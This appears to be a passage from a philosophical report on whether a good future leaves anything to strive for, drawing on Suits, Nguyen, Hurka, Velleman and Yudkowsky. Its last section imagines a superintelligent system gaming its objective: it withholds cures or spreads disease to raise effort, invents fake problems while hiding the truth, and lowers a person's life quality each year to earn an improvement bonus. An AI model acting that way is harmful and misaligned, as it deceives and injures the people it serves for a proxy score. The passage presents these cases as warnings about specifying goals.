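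Striving of this sort can still hurt. The brother may never forgive him, and people will fall in love with people who don't love them back. Their unhappiness may well be a deficiency, but granting their wish would mean overriding someone else's decision, so nobody could remove it that way. Premise 4 rules out only removable deficiencies, so it probably doesn't rule out this one, unless making the unhappy person stop caring counts as removing it.

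### Competition without end

Schwitzgebel also argues that the world would not stay solved. Evolution needs only beings that reproduce at different rates and pass on the traits that affect those rates. The first advanced AI that can copy itself and keep its descendants' design stable will start an evolutionary lineage. If the descendants multiply faster than they die, their numbers will grow exponentially. Other lineages will compete with them, and even beings with no interest in reproducing will have to compete for resources.

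More resources would only delay scarcity. Schwitzgebel imagines a civilisation that spreads at 99.99% of the speed of light and captures 99.99% of the energy it reaches. Its energy would still be finite at any time, and exponential growth would eventually use it all. By the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's, a population of ten billion growing by 1% a year would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe in about 16,200 years. Someone who wanted to turn a mountain into candy might then find that ten thousand superintelligences wanted to use the same mountain for something else.

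Schwitzgebel doesn't predict that the competition will be hostile, because evolution often rewards cooperation and might favour beings with artistic taste or great benevolence. He concludes that the inhabitants of such a world would have difficult and important things to do, unlike bored, spoiled children.

People in a utopian future might have much worse problems than boredom. Exponential population growth in a finite space has to stop eventually, either because fewer beings are born or because more of them die. The Bayesian Investor blog, in a 2024 review of *Deep Utopia*, describes a Malthusian danger that population might grow until wealth per person was no longer close to utopian. The reviewer complains that Bostrom raises this problem without making clear how uncomfortable the trade-offs would be. People struggling to get enough energy to stay alive would have something to strive for,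 but only because the poverty that a good future was supposed to end had come back.

Leaving harm in place might not even give ordinary people a purpose. A woman who wants to keep her garden can't hold off ten thousand superintelligences, no matter how hard she works. She would be like the billionaire who can't get a longer yacht by working for it, except that she might need the garden to live.

People could avoid this outcome by limiting how fast they reproduce. Yudkowsky's essay suggests a limit that would still allow families. If people never died and each had one child, the population would grow by the same number each generation instead of multiplying, and a civilisation spreading through space could keep up. Schwitzgebel suspects that such restraint would be unstable, because a single lineage that ignored the limit would soon outgrow the others.

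Whether he is right depends on whether anyone could stop that lineage early. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that advanced AI might lead to a singleton, his term for a world coordinated at the highest level. A singleton could presumably enforce a limit on reproduction, although it could also become a tyranny. People would have to keep arguing about who may have children and who enforces the rules. Astral Codex Ten suggests that politics could remain a source of meaning in utopia, and arguing about such a limit could occupy people for a very long time without anyone going hungry.

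## Games and other difficulties people choose

Scarcity gives people something to strive for only by accident, and scarcity of food or energy harms them. People could make their own difficulties instead. A golfer could carry her ball to the hole and drop it in, but she hits it with a club because she wants to play golf. Machines that could put the ball in the hole for her wouldn't spoil her game, since she already has an easier way to do it and doesn't use it.

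### What makes something a game

The philosopher Bernard Suits (2014), in *The Grasshopper*, gives a definition of playing a game that later defenders of games have built on. The book first came out in 1978. It is a comic dialogue in defence of the grasshopper in Aesop's fable, who played all summer while the ant worked and had no food when winter came. The definition has four parts:

1. The player has a goal that makes sense outside the game. A golfer wants the ball to be in the hole, and a mountaineer wants to be standing on the summit.
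2. The player uses only means that the rules permit, such as hitting the ball with a club.
3. The rules forbid more efficient means. The golfer may not carry the ball to the hole, and the mountaineer may not take a helicopter.
4. The player accepts these rules because they make the activity possible.

Suits calls having the ball in the hole the prelusory goal of golf, from the Latin *ludus* (game). Winning is a separate goal because it makes sense "only in terms of the game in which it figures" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2026).

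The player's acceptance matters because people often use inefficient means without playing a game. In *Games and the Good*, his debate with Tasioulas about what makes games valuable, Thomas Hurka gives the example of a farmer who harvests his field by hand because he can't afford a machine. The farmer isn't playing a game, because he would much rather have the machine.

The player's attitude can look absurd to an outsider. In an exchange reprinted in Broadview Press's *Philosophizing About Games*, a man on his way to a concert at C can't see why he shouldn't go through B. A runner explains that he likes trying to beat his rival from A to C without going through B. People must have thought the man was in the race too. In the short version of his definition, Suits calls playing a game "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

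The definition doesn't cover everything people call a game. Nguyen (2019) points out in *Games and the Art of Agency* that some storytelling games seem to have no obstacles. But the definition does fit games that involve striving, which are the ones relevant to premise 1.

### Why the golfer isn't deprived

Until a golfer gets the ball into the hole, the result they're striving for is absent. But a ball in a hole isn't worth having, so premise 3 doesn't make its absence a deficiency. If golf is worth playing, the argument's unstated assumption that anything worth striving for is worth having is false.

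The golfer may also want to win, or to finish the round in under ninety strokes, and she may well think that worth achieving. Not having done it yet makes her no more deprived than the violinist who hasn't yet learned her sonata.

Hurka observes in the New Statesman (2019) that golfers don't wish they could use their hands, and that a mountaineer would refuse a helicopter ride. A starving man, by contrast, wouldn't normally turn down a meal to keep looking for one. If someone would refuse an easy way of getting what they lack, the lack probably isn't a deficiency. This is only a rough guide, because a starving man might refuse food out of pride.

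### Suits's utopia and how it ends

Suits imagines a utopia where people can order whatever they want by telepathy. As Hurka describes it, one inhabitant decides to build houses by carpentry instead, because carpentry takes more skill. Nobody needs him to, so his carpentry has become a game. He wants a house, but he follows a rule against getting it the easy way because he wants to do carpentry. Farming and scientific research could become games in the same way. Suits concludes that playing games would be everyone's main occupation, and that it is therefore the highest good.

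The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. Games might take up most of people's time in utopia only because there was no work to do. People there could also love one another and listen to music, and neither is a game. Hurka accepts that playing games is good in itself but thinks many other things have comparable value.

*The Grasshopper* ends less cheerfully, with its hero's vision of utopians who come to believe that their carpentry and science are necessary work. If anyone convinced them that they had only been playing games, they would no longer find their lives worth living. *Utopia is Intelligible and Game-Playing is What Makes Utopia Intelligible* (2016) lists three visions of humanity's fate in the book: oblivion, delusion and "really magnificent games".

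The utopians' despair is understandable, but it comes partly from learning that they have been wrong about their whole lives. A woman who gave decades to a charity and then learned that the money had never reached anyone would despair too. A golfer doesn't risk that kind of discovery, because she has always known that nobody needs her to get the ball in the hole.

It is more worrying that the utopians came to believe their work was necessary. Presumably they couldn't be content with games they knew were games. If most people are like that, a future with only games left to strive for would suit few people. But Suits's vision is a story, so we can't learn from it how many people would react this way.

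### How much a trivial goal can be worth

Hurka thinks games are good for two reasons. They are difficult, like the achievements Bradford describes, and people who play for love of the game value that difficulty for itself, which he counts as a further good. He mentions the baseball player Pete Rose, who was disliked for how much he would do to win. Near the end of a World Series game in 1975, Rose told an opposing coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. Rose's team lost, and he said much the same afterwards.

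To show how difficulty could give value to the pursuit of a trivial goal, Hurka offers a simple model, which he admits is artificial. Each goal that a person reaches without relying on luck is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal she reached as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are therefore worth seven units. Suppose instead that four small goals serve two larger ones, two each, and that these serve a final goal. Each small goal is worth 1. Each larger goal is worth 3, because two others served it, and the final goal is worth 7, because six others served it:

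4 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 7 = 17

The total depends on how the goals are connected, so the final goal can be as trivial as getting a ball in a hole. But the player has to reach it. If bad luck stops her at the last step, the final goal isn't counted and the total falls to 10.

The woman counting sand is a problem for this model, because every grain she counts is a means to the final number, so she would get an enormous score. Hurka can avoid this result because he allows that an achievement may have little value if its smaller goals are all of the same repetitive kind. That gives him a reason to prefer golf to counting, since a golfer has to drive, putt, play out of bunkers and plan her strokes.

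Hurka still ranks games below equally difficult work that does some good. He thinks Tiger Woods and Garry Kasparov deserve less admiration than Nelson Mandela. John Tasioulas replies that the main good in games is play rather than achievement, so an easy game of catch could be well worth playing.

### Playing for the sake of the struggle

C. Thi Nguyen also doubts that difficulty is the point of every game. He distinguishes two reasons for trying to win. In achievement play, people value winning for its own sake or for what it brings, such as prize money. In striving play, they adopt the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle.

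Nguyen's example is racquetball, which he took up with his wife for health and enjoyment. Suppose a professional offered free lessons to him alone. If he wanted to win as often as possible, he should accept. He thinks it would be quite reasonable to refuse, because the lessons would spoil their evenly matched games. Yet he can enjoy those games only if he tries wholeheartedly to win while playing.

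He describes a party game that illustrates the same point. Everyone puts a paper bag over their head and stumbles about trying to pull off other people's bags. The last player with a bag on has won, and the best part is watching how long she takes to realise it. The game is fun only if the players try to win, even though winning isn't why anybody plays.

According to Nguyen, people often want the struggle because of how it feels to act well. A rock climber may find a movement elegant because it solves a problem in the climb, and may find that her abilities are only just enough for it. Designers can adjust a game's goals and rules until players often have this experience, but people trying to cure cancer can't adjust the disease to suit their abilities. Nguyen adds that an easy game may be worth playing for the feeling of power and ease it gives.

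He calls the aim of winning a disposable end, because striving players adopt it for the game and then drop it. Friends at a board game may work hard all evening to collect green tokens, then sweep them into a plastic bag. This reduces the harm of failure that Bradford described, since the loser soon stops caring about the tokens. But the winner stops caring too, so winning adds little to her life beyond the evening she spent playing.

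### When nothing is at stake

Nothing important depends on struggles like these, and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Nguyen quotes, thinks this is part of their appeal. He says it can be a relief to retreat into a world where it is very clear what matters and also very clear that it doesn't really matter. But people need something to be relieved from. A surgeon may love her chess evenings because nobody's life depends on them, and she might love them less if she had no operations to perform.

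Players can raise the stakes by adding danger. Nguyen imagines having himself dropped into the Alaskan backcountry and trying to get out alive on his own. The stakes are then real, but he risks the kind of harm that a good future ought to prevent.

In his essay *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky asks for something less drastic. He thinks that in a race it matters that the other runners are real, that the runner could lose, and that she relies on her own skill and willpower. A race can meet these conditions without harming anyone. Yudkowsky also describes how people might lose such challenges by trying to make life easier. Machines do all the work, so people play computer games. The games take effort, so programmers write software to help people play them. In the end people stare forever at a screen showing "YOU WIN". He suggests aiming to remove low-quality work and make room for high-quality work,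 rather than to eliminate all work.

A reader who commented on the essay had lost interest in an online role-playing game for another reason. He wrote that people call an extraordinarily efficient method an invention in the real world but cheating in a game. This follows from Suits's definition, in which the rules exist to forbid efficient means. People who love inventing things may find games restrictive, though they can still be ingenious within the rules, as high jumpers were when they began going over the bar backwards.

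### Danaher's utopia of games

In *Automation and utopia*, Danaher welcomes a future full of games. He argues that work is a source of misery for most people, and that if machines freed them from need, they could flourish by inventing and playing games and by exploring virtual worlds. According to the Dublin Review of Books, he also considers a future in which people merge with machines, but rejects it because it would make them too dependent on technology and would still require a life of work. He thinks that "the arc of human history bends towards the utopia of games".

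Danaher accepts that this looks like a retreat from reality, but defends it. He claims that much of what people now call reality is virtual, and that what they call virtual is real. A job title might be an example, because, like a chess title, it exists only as long as people recognise it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that a promotion is serious and a tournament isn't. It is less convincing about a nurse's work, because her patients' pain doesn't depend on anyone recognising it.

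The philosopher Christopher Yorke has asked what people would play in Suits's utopia. Suits wanted people to start devising wonderful games now, but didn't say what they would be like. Yorke argues that most familiar games would be unsuitable. Nobody in this utopia can come to harm, which rules out boxing, and players with endless time to study would eventually find even chess boring. Danaher replies that advanced medicine could quickly heal a boxer's injuries, and that people might be unable to follow a solution that a machine had found. He also thinks people could move on to new games when the old ones became dull. People still enjoy chess even though computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, which gives his view some support.

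### Quitting and pretending

A golfer can pick up her ball and go home whenever she likes, which might make it hard to take the game seriously. Nguyen answers that people can put their reasons for playing out of mind. He tells the story of a ten-year-old who so enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly that he kept giving his father money to keep the game going. The boy hadn't understood that players are supposed to try to win, not to make the fun last. Most adults can focus on winning while they play, and still stay aware enough of the rest of their lives to stop if a fire alarm goes off.

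Nguyen's answer assumes that players have a life outside the game that gives them a reason to play. He plays racquetball partly for his health, and in a post-instrumental world nanobots could keep him healthy. He would still have his wife's company and the pleasure of a good rally as reasons to play. Even in a utopia of games, then, people would have to want some things that aren't games, such as company or beauty.

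Nguyen thinks a player can drop a disposable end without much damage to her lasting values. In *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, Camp doubts that people can manage their motives so neatly, because human agency isn't that stable or unified. Without this assumption, Camp argues, games look more like life and "both look riskier". If so, walking away may be harder than the objection supposes. A chess player who can't sleep after a defeat is taking the game seriously, and she may be unable to stop even if she wants to.

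Players really do want to win, and that aim decides what they do. Nguyen contrasts them with a con man who pretends to love a millionaire. The con man's real aim is money, so he will undermine his victim's confidence if that makes the victim easier to control. Playing to win also differs from make-believe. A chess player in check actually looks for a way out, while children who run from tree stumps they call bears don't really want to escape. If they did, they would leave the forest, but they run towards more stumps because they want to be chased.

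The philosopher Elijah Millgram raises a harder problem. He argues that nobody can acquire a real desire just because it would be useful to have. He imagines a car salesman who takes a pill that makes him want a moonroof, so that his enthusiasm will help him sell cars. Later he loses his job and can buy a car at a discount. He remembers why he took the pill and won't pay for the moonroof, so Millgram concludes that he never really wanted one. Nguyen replies that the salesman only needed to have the desire, whereas a player needs to act on hers. She won't get the struggle she wanted unless she really tries to win.

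### Purpose as a gift

Bostrom hopes that AI could provide artificial purpose by designing tasks that make full use of people's enhanced abilities. Someone who gives up such a task may let nobody down. Bostrom calls a request from a friend, such as to give a wedding speech, the "gift of purpose", according to Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*.

Suppose a woman asks an old friend to build her a bookcase. She wants one that he has made, which rules out the efficient method, just as the rules of golf do. But he can't change her wish by himself. Once he has promised, giving up would let her down, so he has something real at stake and a reason not to quit. The only hardship for her is keeping her books on the floor for a few weeks.

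She could be pretending to want the bookcase, though. If she asked for it only because he seemed listless, he might feel like one of Suits's utopians when he found out. Deciding to care may not help, because she would lose her reason for wanting the bookcase as soon as he found something else to do. But people often value things because of who made them, as parents value their children's drawings, and nobody has to arrange this for anyone's benefit.

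The gift of purpose also depends on having friends. A lonely man might get no such requests, even if he needed them more than anyone. A machine could set him any number of puzzles, but it couldn't give him a friend who wanted a bookcase built by him.

### Chess, a promise and a cure

The objections apply very differently to a game of chess, a promise to a friend, and a cure that someone leaves undiscovered so that a researcher can look for it.

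| Case | What is missing | Who is worse off meanwhile | What happens if the person gives up | Would the machine's result do instead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Checkmate | Nobody | The game ends early | No, because the player wants to find the moves herself |
| A promised bookcase | A bookcase that the friend has made | Nobody, apart from a little inconvenience | He lets his friend down | No, because she wants his |
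| A cure left undiscovered | A treatment | The patients | The patients stay ill | Yes, for the patients |

The researcher's rule against asking a machine differs from the rules of a game because the patients who suffer for it haven't accepted it. She might say that she is playing a game too, since she has a goal and accepts the rule so that she can do the research. But her striving is remedial, because it depends on a deficiency in the patients' lives.

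Yudkowsky imagines someone who has spent twenty years working on a cure for cancer, learning a great deal and making friends. An alien superintelligence then offers a cure for thirty dollars. He thinks the researcher should take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun in solving the problem.

She could give the cure to the hospitals and continue her research, like the mathematician who doesn't look up the proof. She would then be playing what Hurka calls the game of medicine, without harming anyone.

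Like Dietz, Hurka thinks she would still miss something, in her case the further good of actually curing people. He compares this with G. E. Moore's observation that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain. Compassion may be a great good, but it would be cruel to hurt someone in order to feel it. Hurka thinks a world of difficult games could still be better on balance than any world where people had useful work to do.

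## Whether the two wishes contradict each other

When Hurka judges that a world of games could be better on balance, he assumes that people can weigh its gains against its losses. They can do this if the wish for a future that lacks nothing important only competes with the wish for something to strive for. But if the two wishes contradict each other, no future could satisfy both, so there would be nothing to weigh.

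### Contradictions, compromises and circles

A man who wants his front door to be both locked and unlocked at midnight wants something impossible. Suppose another man wants to live by the sea and also near his daughter, who lives far inland. Each of his wishes makes sense, and although he can't fully satisfy both, he might settle for a town halfway between.

Preferences can also run in a circle. Suppose a woman would rather have a flat than a house, a house than a boat, and a boat than a flat. She has no favourite, because for each home there is another she likes better. If she will pay a little for each swap she prefers, a dealer can keep trading with her until she is back in the home she started with and has less money. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump.

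Suppose the mathematician can choose between two lives. In the finished life she proves her conjecture at thirty and has no project after that. In the striving life she works on the conjecture until she dies and never proves it. Her wish to have the proof favours the finished life, and her wish to have something to work on favours the striving one. She is in the same position as the man who wants both the sea and his daughter, and she can choose either life without contradicting herself. Many people would ask for a compromise, in which she finds the proof at fifty and starts on another conjecture.

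She would contradict herself only if she wanted to have this proof and lack it at the same time, and hardly anyone who hopes for a good future wants that. Wanting to achieve an aim is also different from wanting to have aims. A school-leaver who doesn't know what to do with her life may badly want an aim. She gets one when she decides to become a doctor, years before she qualifies, and after qualifying she can get another by taking up research.

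People long to reach a goal and then, as Landau observed, miss the struggle, but they need not be going in a circle. While a mathematician is searching for a proof, she would pay to have it, and once she has it, she would pay to be searching again. She keeps the first proof and searches for a different one, so she hasn't returned to where she began.

### Preferring a whole history

The mathematician can combine her two wishes in one consistent ranking if she ranks whole histories, including how each outcome came about. Her first choice might be to search for ten years and find the proof, her second to have a machine tell her the proof at the start, and her last to search all her life and fail. Someone who cared only about the final result would be indifferent between the first two histories, since the mathematician ends up knowing the proof in both.

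AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, uses the example of air travel to show that such preferences are common. Someone who flies abroad and back pays the airline and ends up where she started, so the airline could claim to have money-pumped her. But this doesn't worry her, because she wanted the trip.

But this defence can make almost anything look consistent. The woman who keeps paying to swap homes, for example, might simply love moving. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, any behaviour could come from someone who ranks the exact history it produces above every other. If the history a person actually lives scores 1 and every other history scores 0, she gets the top score whatever she does.

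The AI researcher Rohin Shah has used this point to argue that consistency alone doesn't show that a system is pursuing a goal. According to *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, he reasons that any behaviour maximises some utility function, which is a rule that gives each possibility a number, but that not all behaviour is directed at a goal. The comment accepts this as technically sound but argues that Shah misses an important connection between consistency and goals.

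So it isn't enough to say that some ranking of histories contains both wishes. A ranking is more informative if someone states it before the choices are made, because the choices can then show that it is wrong. The mathematician's ranking implies that she would refuse the machine's proof if she knew she would find it herself, but accept it if she knew she would fail. If she refused it in both cases, she would have described her preferences wrongly.

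### A life that starts below the ceiling

A scoring rule can make a preference over histories definite. In this example, invented for this report, a life lasts 100 years and each year has a quality of at most 10 points. A year in which quality rises by 0.1 points, enough to notice, earns 3 extra points.

A person who stays at 10 throughout scores 1,000. Another person starts at 7 and improves for 30 years until she reaches 10. She averages 1.5 points below the ceiling during those years, so she loses 45 points, but she gains 90 for improving and scores 1,045 in total.

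| Starting quality | Years of improvement | Points lost below the ceiling | Points gained from improving | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 30 | 45 | 90 | 1,045 |
| 5 | 50 | 125 | 150 | 1,025 |
| 4 | 60 | 180 | 180 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 100 | 500 | 300 | 800 |

In general, a person who improves for *n* years scores

1,000 + 3*n* − 0.05*n*²

The score is highest when *n* is 30. Starting lower adds another year of improvement, worth 3 points, but makes every other year of the climb 0.1 points worse. Once the climb is longer than 30 years, those losses add up to more than 3 points.

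The rule gives each life a single number, so it can't rank lives in a circle. It shows that one coherent standard can rank a life that starts below the ceiling above one that stays at the ceiling, although the result depends on how much improvement is worth. If each year of improvement added only 1 point, the best life would start at 9, and if it added 0.05 or less, no life would score higher than one that stayed at 10. A machine that maximised the score would also have a reason to hold people down to the best starting level.

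A person who starts at 7 may not be deprived at all by this standard. If the bonus belongs to the year in which she earns it, her first year is worth slightly more than 10, and every later year of her climb is worth more still. On the same assumption, a person who starts at 5 is worse off for about twenty years than she would be at the ceiling. But the bonus may not belong to particular years. *When the Shape of a Life Matters* argues that one kind of shape can be good or bad for people at particular moments, but another kind can't.

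Under this rule, the reason a person starts at 7 also makes no difference to her score. She might not yet have learned any sonatas, or she might be hungry. The rule also counts improvement whether or not she worked for it, so someone whose machine makes her a little more cheerful every year gets the same 1,045 points as someone who spends those years learning mathematics.

### Velleman's two lives

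In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman gives a reason to care about improvement but would reject the scoring rule. He compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in success and a peaceful retirement with one that begins blissfully and ends in misery. Even if both contain the same total of good and bad moments, he expects most people to think the improving life better. He doesn't insist that they are right, only that their view is reasonable, which it couldn't be if the value of a life were just the sum of its moments.

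One explanation is that good things count for more when they come late in life. Velleman doubts this. He thinks a politician who knew only that he would have ten successful years might not care whether they came in his thirties or his fifties. But he would care if he learned that the early success would come before a collapse and the late success after a long climb. On Velleman's account, later events change what earlier ones mean. Years out of office turn out to have been a good investment if they end in an election victory, but superfluous if they end because the politician wins the lottery and retires, even if he is just as well off from then on.

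This is why Velleman thinks no formula can calculate the value of a life from how well each moment goes, even if it accounts for the order of the moments. The scoring rule could give the 3 points only for improvements a person worked for, but the score still wouldn't reflect whether her earlier failures had taught her anything. The rule can show that a preference for improvement is coherent, but it shouldn't be used to measure how good anyone's life is.

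Velleman's comparison gives less support to starting low than it may seem to. He compares two lives with equal total well-being, one that improves and one that declines. Someone who prefers the improving life could still think that a life as good as possible throughout would be better than either.

### What people choose when order matters

Experiments on how people order good and bad events leave the same gap. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked 95 Harvard students to choose between free dinners at a fancy French restaurant and a local Greek one. Most preferred the French dinner, and 80% of those who did wanted it in one month rather than two. But when they could have both dinners, one in a month and the other in two months, 57% of them put the French dinner second.

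Loewenstein and Prelec also asked 48 visitors to a Chicago museum to schedule one weekend with friends and another with an irritating aunt who cooked horribly. When the weekends were consecutive, 90% chose to see the aunt first, but only 52% did when the weekends were six months apart.

These answers can be consistent if people care about the whole arrangement, because they can prefer to end a fortnight well and still not want to wait six months for their friends. The answers look inconsistent if each weekend has its own fixed importance. In that case, someone who always saves the friends for the later of two consecutive weekends seems to think each weekend matters more than the one before, so she should be especially keen to save them for a weekend six months away. Yet nearly half the visitors wanted to see their friends at once.

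Nobody in these experiments had to give up a dinner to get a better order. The formula that Loewenstein and Prelec propose shows why this matters:

value = total + *β* × (sum of *d*) + *σ* × (sum of |*d*|)

After each period, *d* is how far a person has fallen behind an even share of the total, and |*d*| is its size regardless of sign. A positive *β* means she likes improvement, and a negative *σ* means she likes good things to be spread evenly.

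For example, three years at 9, 9 and 9 and three years at 8, 9 and 10 both total 27. The improving sequence is one point behind an even share after the first year and again after the second, so its value is 27 + 2(*β* + *σ*). It beats the steady sequence if *β* + *σ* is above zero. But it beats three years at 10, which total 30, only if *β* + *σ* is above 1.5. The dinners suggest that many people prefer a rise to a fall, but not that they would accept so much less in total to get one.

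Some people might be happy to stay at the ceiling. Loewenstein and Prelec describe a "dread orientation", in which a person would sacrifice something to avoid a decline but nothing to turn a steady sequence into a rising one. The preference for improvement also seems to depend on what is improving. *Better is worse, worse is better* reports a small classroom survey in which an overwhelming majority preferred to receive 300 yuan in 26 weeks and 200 yuan in 52 weeks, rather than the smaller payment first. This may tell us little about lives, since people can save money they receive early but can't save a happy childhood for later.

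### Whether a good future can contain a deficiency

According to premise 4, a good future contains no removable deficiency. Suppose the person who starts at 5 is worse off in her first years than she ought to be. Someone could raise her to 10 at once, but she would then lose the improvement, and her life as a whole would be worse by the scoring rule. Anyone who accepts that kind of trade-off has to weaken the premise. The weaker premise is that a good future contains no deficiency that people could remove without giving up something worth more.

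Isaiah Berlin, the philosopher and historian of ideas, thought that people could never avoid choosing between good things. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he calls a perfect whole in which all good things coexist "conceptually incoherent". If the wolves have total liberty, the lambs die, and strict justice isn't compatible with mercy. In *A Message to the 21st Century*, an address he wrote in 1994, he adds that he must always choose "between peace and excitement", and that people cannot have everything they want even in theory.

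Berlin gives examples rather than a proof, and the conflict between having and seeking is milder than most of them. A wolf can't eat a lamb and leave it free, but a mathematician can have one proof while she looks for another, and someone can have a peaceful winter and an exciting summer. The mathematician still has to give something up, because she can't both discover a proof for herself and know it from the start.

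Berlin says in *Two Concepts of Liberty* that when people agree on their ends, the only questions left are technical ones, which experts or machines could answer. The question of how many years of searching are worth giving up to have a proof sooner is about ends, so a machine could not answer it without information about what people value.

Berlin insisted on this for a political reason. He thought people who believe in a perfect society will accept any sacrifice to achieve it, and he blamed that belief for the mass murders of the twentieth century. His remedy was compromise, such as giving up some liberty for some equality. But values do not always conflict. Someone who wants to leave a disease uncured because good things conflict has to say which good thing the cure would destroy.

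### If every world could be better

Even if people have to compromise, one compromise might be the best, just as starting at 7 is best under the scoring rule. Some philosophers of religion think there is no best possible world. *The Problem of No Best World* (Kraay, 2010) examines the view that God could always make a better world than any given one, much as there is always a larger number. If this is right and a world is good only when nothing could improve it, then no world is good.

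Critics of belief in God base an argument on this view. If a world could have been better, they say, then making it could have been a better act, and its maker could have been a better being. So no maker of worlds could be unsurpassable. Kraay points out that the argument would still apply if evil were impossible, because it depends only on whether worlds can be improved. Similarly, one more good quartet could improve a society in which nobody suffered any deficiency.

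Daniel and Francis Howard-Snyder reply that God could sort worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones and choose at random among the acceptable. They suggest, for example, excluding worlds in which anyone's life is not worth living or anyone suffers gratuitously. Kraay objects that if worlds can always be better, standards can probably always be higher too, so God would have no highest standard to use. This is a serious objection if God has to be unsurpassable. But people planning a future need only a standard they can defend, even if a higher one is possible, just as a doctor can call a patient healthy who could be fitter.

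There may be a best world. One proposal is a multiverse that contains every universe worth creating and no others, since leaving one out or adding one not worth creating would seem to make it worse. Rubio's *In Defense of No Best World* argues that such a multiverse is impossible. A human future with limited resources might also have a best version. But people can call a future good without thinking it is the best possible, just as they can with a holiday.

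### The altruist with nobody left to rescue

Remedial striving is the hardest case because the person who gains a purpose from it is often not the one who suffers. Yudkowsky has considered that altruists might run out of people to help if a superintelligence solved the problems they now work on. His first reaction is that he would sooner step in front of a train than ask for more victims to keep himself occupied. An altruist's unhappiness at having nobody to save is also small compared with that of a mother watching her child die.

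He still takes the worry seriously. People with a purpose tend to be happier, and altruism is part of what he values in humanity and wants to preserve, so he asks whether saving everyone would make the will to save people obsolete. He answers that this is a false dilemma. Altruists now think first of people in extreme danger because so many people are in it. If nobody were, altruists could still care about their friends and families, and about truth, art and freedom. They would no longer have problems so urgent that it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine solves them.

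This is a good answer to the fear that altruists would become self-absorbed. A woman who once worked in famine relief could teach children or write music for her friends, and she would still be acting for other people. It is less reassuring for someone who loves rescue itself, because teaching and writing music don't rescue anyone. Yudkowsky thinks a real purpose outside oneself begins with noticing that other people need something, and that someone who looks for victims because she needs a purpose is still thinking about herself. He allows that the wish to have saved someone can be a useful motive, though not the purest one, and advises people who have it to act now, while there are still people to save.

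The scoring rule shows why coherence can't settle this case. Suppose a patient spends ten years at 5 points a year instead of 10, losing 50 points. Over the same ten years, twenty researchers looking for a cure each gain 3 points a year from their work, or 600 points in all. If we add up everyone's points, we should hide the cure from the researchers and leave the patient ill. That reasoning is consistent, but it treats the patient terribly. He suffers all the harm and gets nothing in return, and the researchers could find other things to do.

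So nobody may leave one person suffering to give others a purpose, however large the total gain. Premise 4 needs to stay strict where one person would suffer for another's benefit, even if people may make trade-offs within their own lives. Consent can matter when the harm is small. A father with a sprained ankle might put off a machine's instant cure for an evening because he likes having his daughter look after him. This is acceptable because the ankle is his and he can ask for the cure whenever he wants.

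## What a superintelligent system would be told to aim at

Most people can see that a stranger's serious illness needs attention right away, while the father's sprained ankle can wait until morning. A superintelligent system would pursue whatever aim its designers managed to give it, and several simple ways of writing down that aim would make it get cases like these badly wrong.

### Scoring results, effort or feelings

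Suppose the system is told to aim only at how things end up. The mathematician ought to have her proof, so the system gives it to her on the first morning. If each year in which she has it counts, even a week's delay would make the result worse. Her search for the proof counts neither for nor against the result, so the system has no reason to leave room for it. People would go on striving only where that was the quickest way to a result, and a superintelligent system would nearly always have a quicker one.

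In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) attributes failures of this kind to what designers leave out. He imagines that human psychology contains hundreds of drives and that the designers write down only ten. The system would then disregard the rest, however loudly people objected. He mentions the science fiction story *With Folded Hands*, whose robots protect people from death, pain and distress but give no weight to liberty. Designers could easily leave striving off the list, because they would have plenty to do themselves.

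Designers who noticed the gap might instead score the system on how much effort people make. Doctors work hardest when many people are ill, so the system would have a reason to withhold cures and, if illness became rare, to spread disease. The designers could tell it to ignore effort that depends on somebody being badly off. But the system would then need a standard for what each life ought to contain to distinguish someone learning the violin from a violinist recovering from a stroke, and the designers had hoped to avoid writing one.

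A system could also aim to give people the feeling of working at something hard and worthwhile. A fake problem would usually be easier to supply than a real one, so a researcher might spend thirty years curing a disease that the system had made up. She would be like Suits's utopians, who took their carpentry for necessary work, and the system would have to keep the truth from her because learning it would spoil the feeling. Yudkowsky warns that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and a system trained to increase measured job satisfaction could likewise raise the measurement without anyone working.

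A better aim would value a person's own effort towards a real goal and rule out avoidable harm along the way. A preference over whole histories can express this aim, but the designers still have to turn it into a rule.

### Handing the scoring rule to an optimiser

The scoring rule invented earlier for comparing lives shows how that can go wrong. It has a ceiling of 10 points a year and gives a 3-point bonus for a rise of 0.1. All the lives compared there, including the best one, which started at 7, rose or stayed level, but the rule also allows lives that fall.

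Suppose a system can set anyone's quality of life as it likes, and a drop costs nothing beyond the quality lost. Every 1 January it knocks a woman down from 10 to 9.9, then lets her climb steadily back by the end of December. Her average for the year is 9.95, and she has improved by 0.1, so she earns the bonus. Over 100 years she scores

100 × (9.95 + 3) = 1,295

A steady 10 would have scored 1,000. So the system makes her life slightly worse every New Year for the sake of the recovery.

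The designers might try to stop this by comparing each year's average with the previous year's, so that a quick dip and recovery no longer counts. The system would then do best with longer cycles. It could drop her to 9.3 and let her climb back to 10 by 0.1 a year, a cycle of eight years including the year of the drop. In each cycle she loses 2.8 points of quality and gains 21 for seven improvements. Her total over a century would be about 1,227, still far higher than if the system left her alone.

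Counting only rises above a person's previous best removes the incentive to knock her down, because the fall loses points and climbing back to 10 earns nothing extra. But a violinist who regained his playing after a stroke would earn no bonus for years of hard work, though his better life would still count. The change also wouldn't stop the system from starting newborns at 7, since a newborn has no previous best to beat.

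This example is invented, and nobody has run it on a real system. Today's AI systems mostly learn from examples and feedback rather than from a formula for the good life, and a system that understood its designers might realise that they never wanted annual setbacks. We can't use the arithmetic to estimate how often real systems would behave like this, but it shows that a rule can sensibly rank every life its author considered and still give the highest score to a life she would have rejected.

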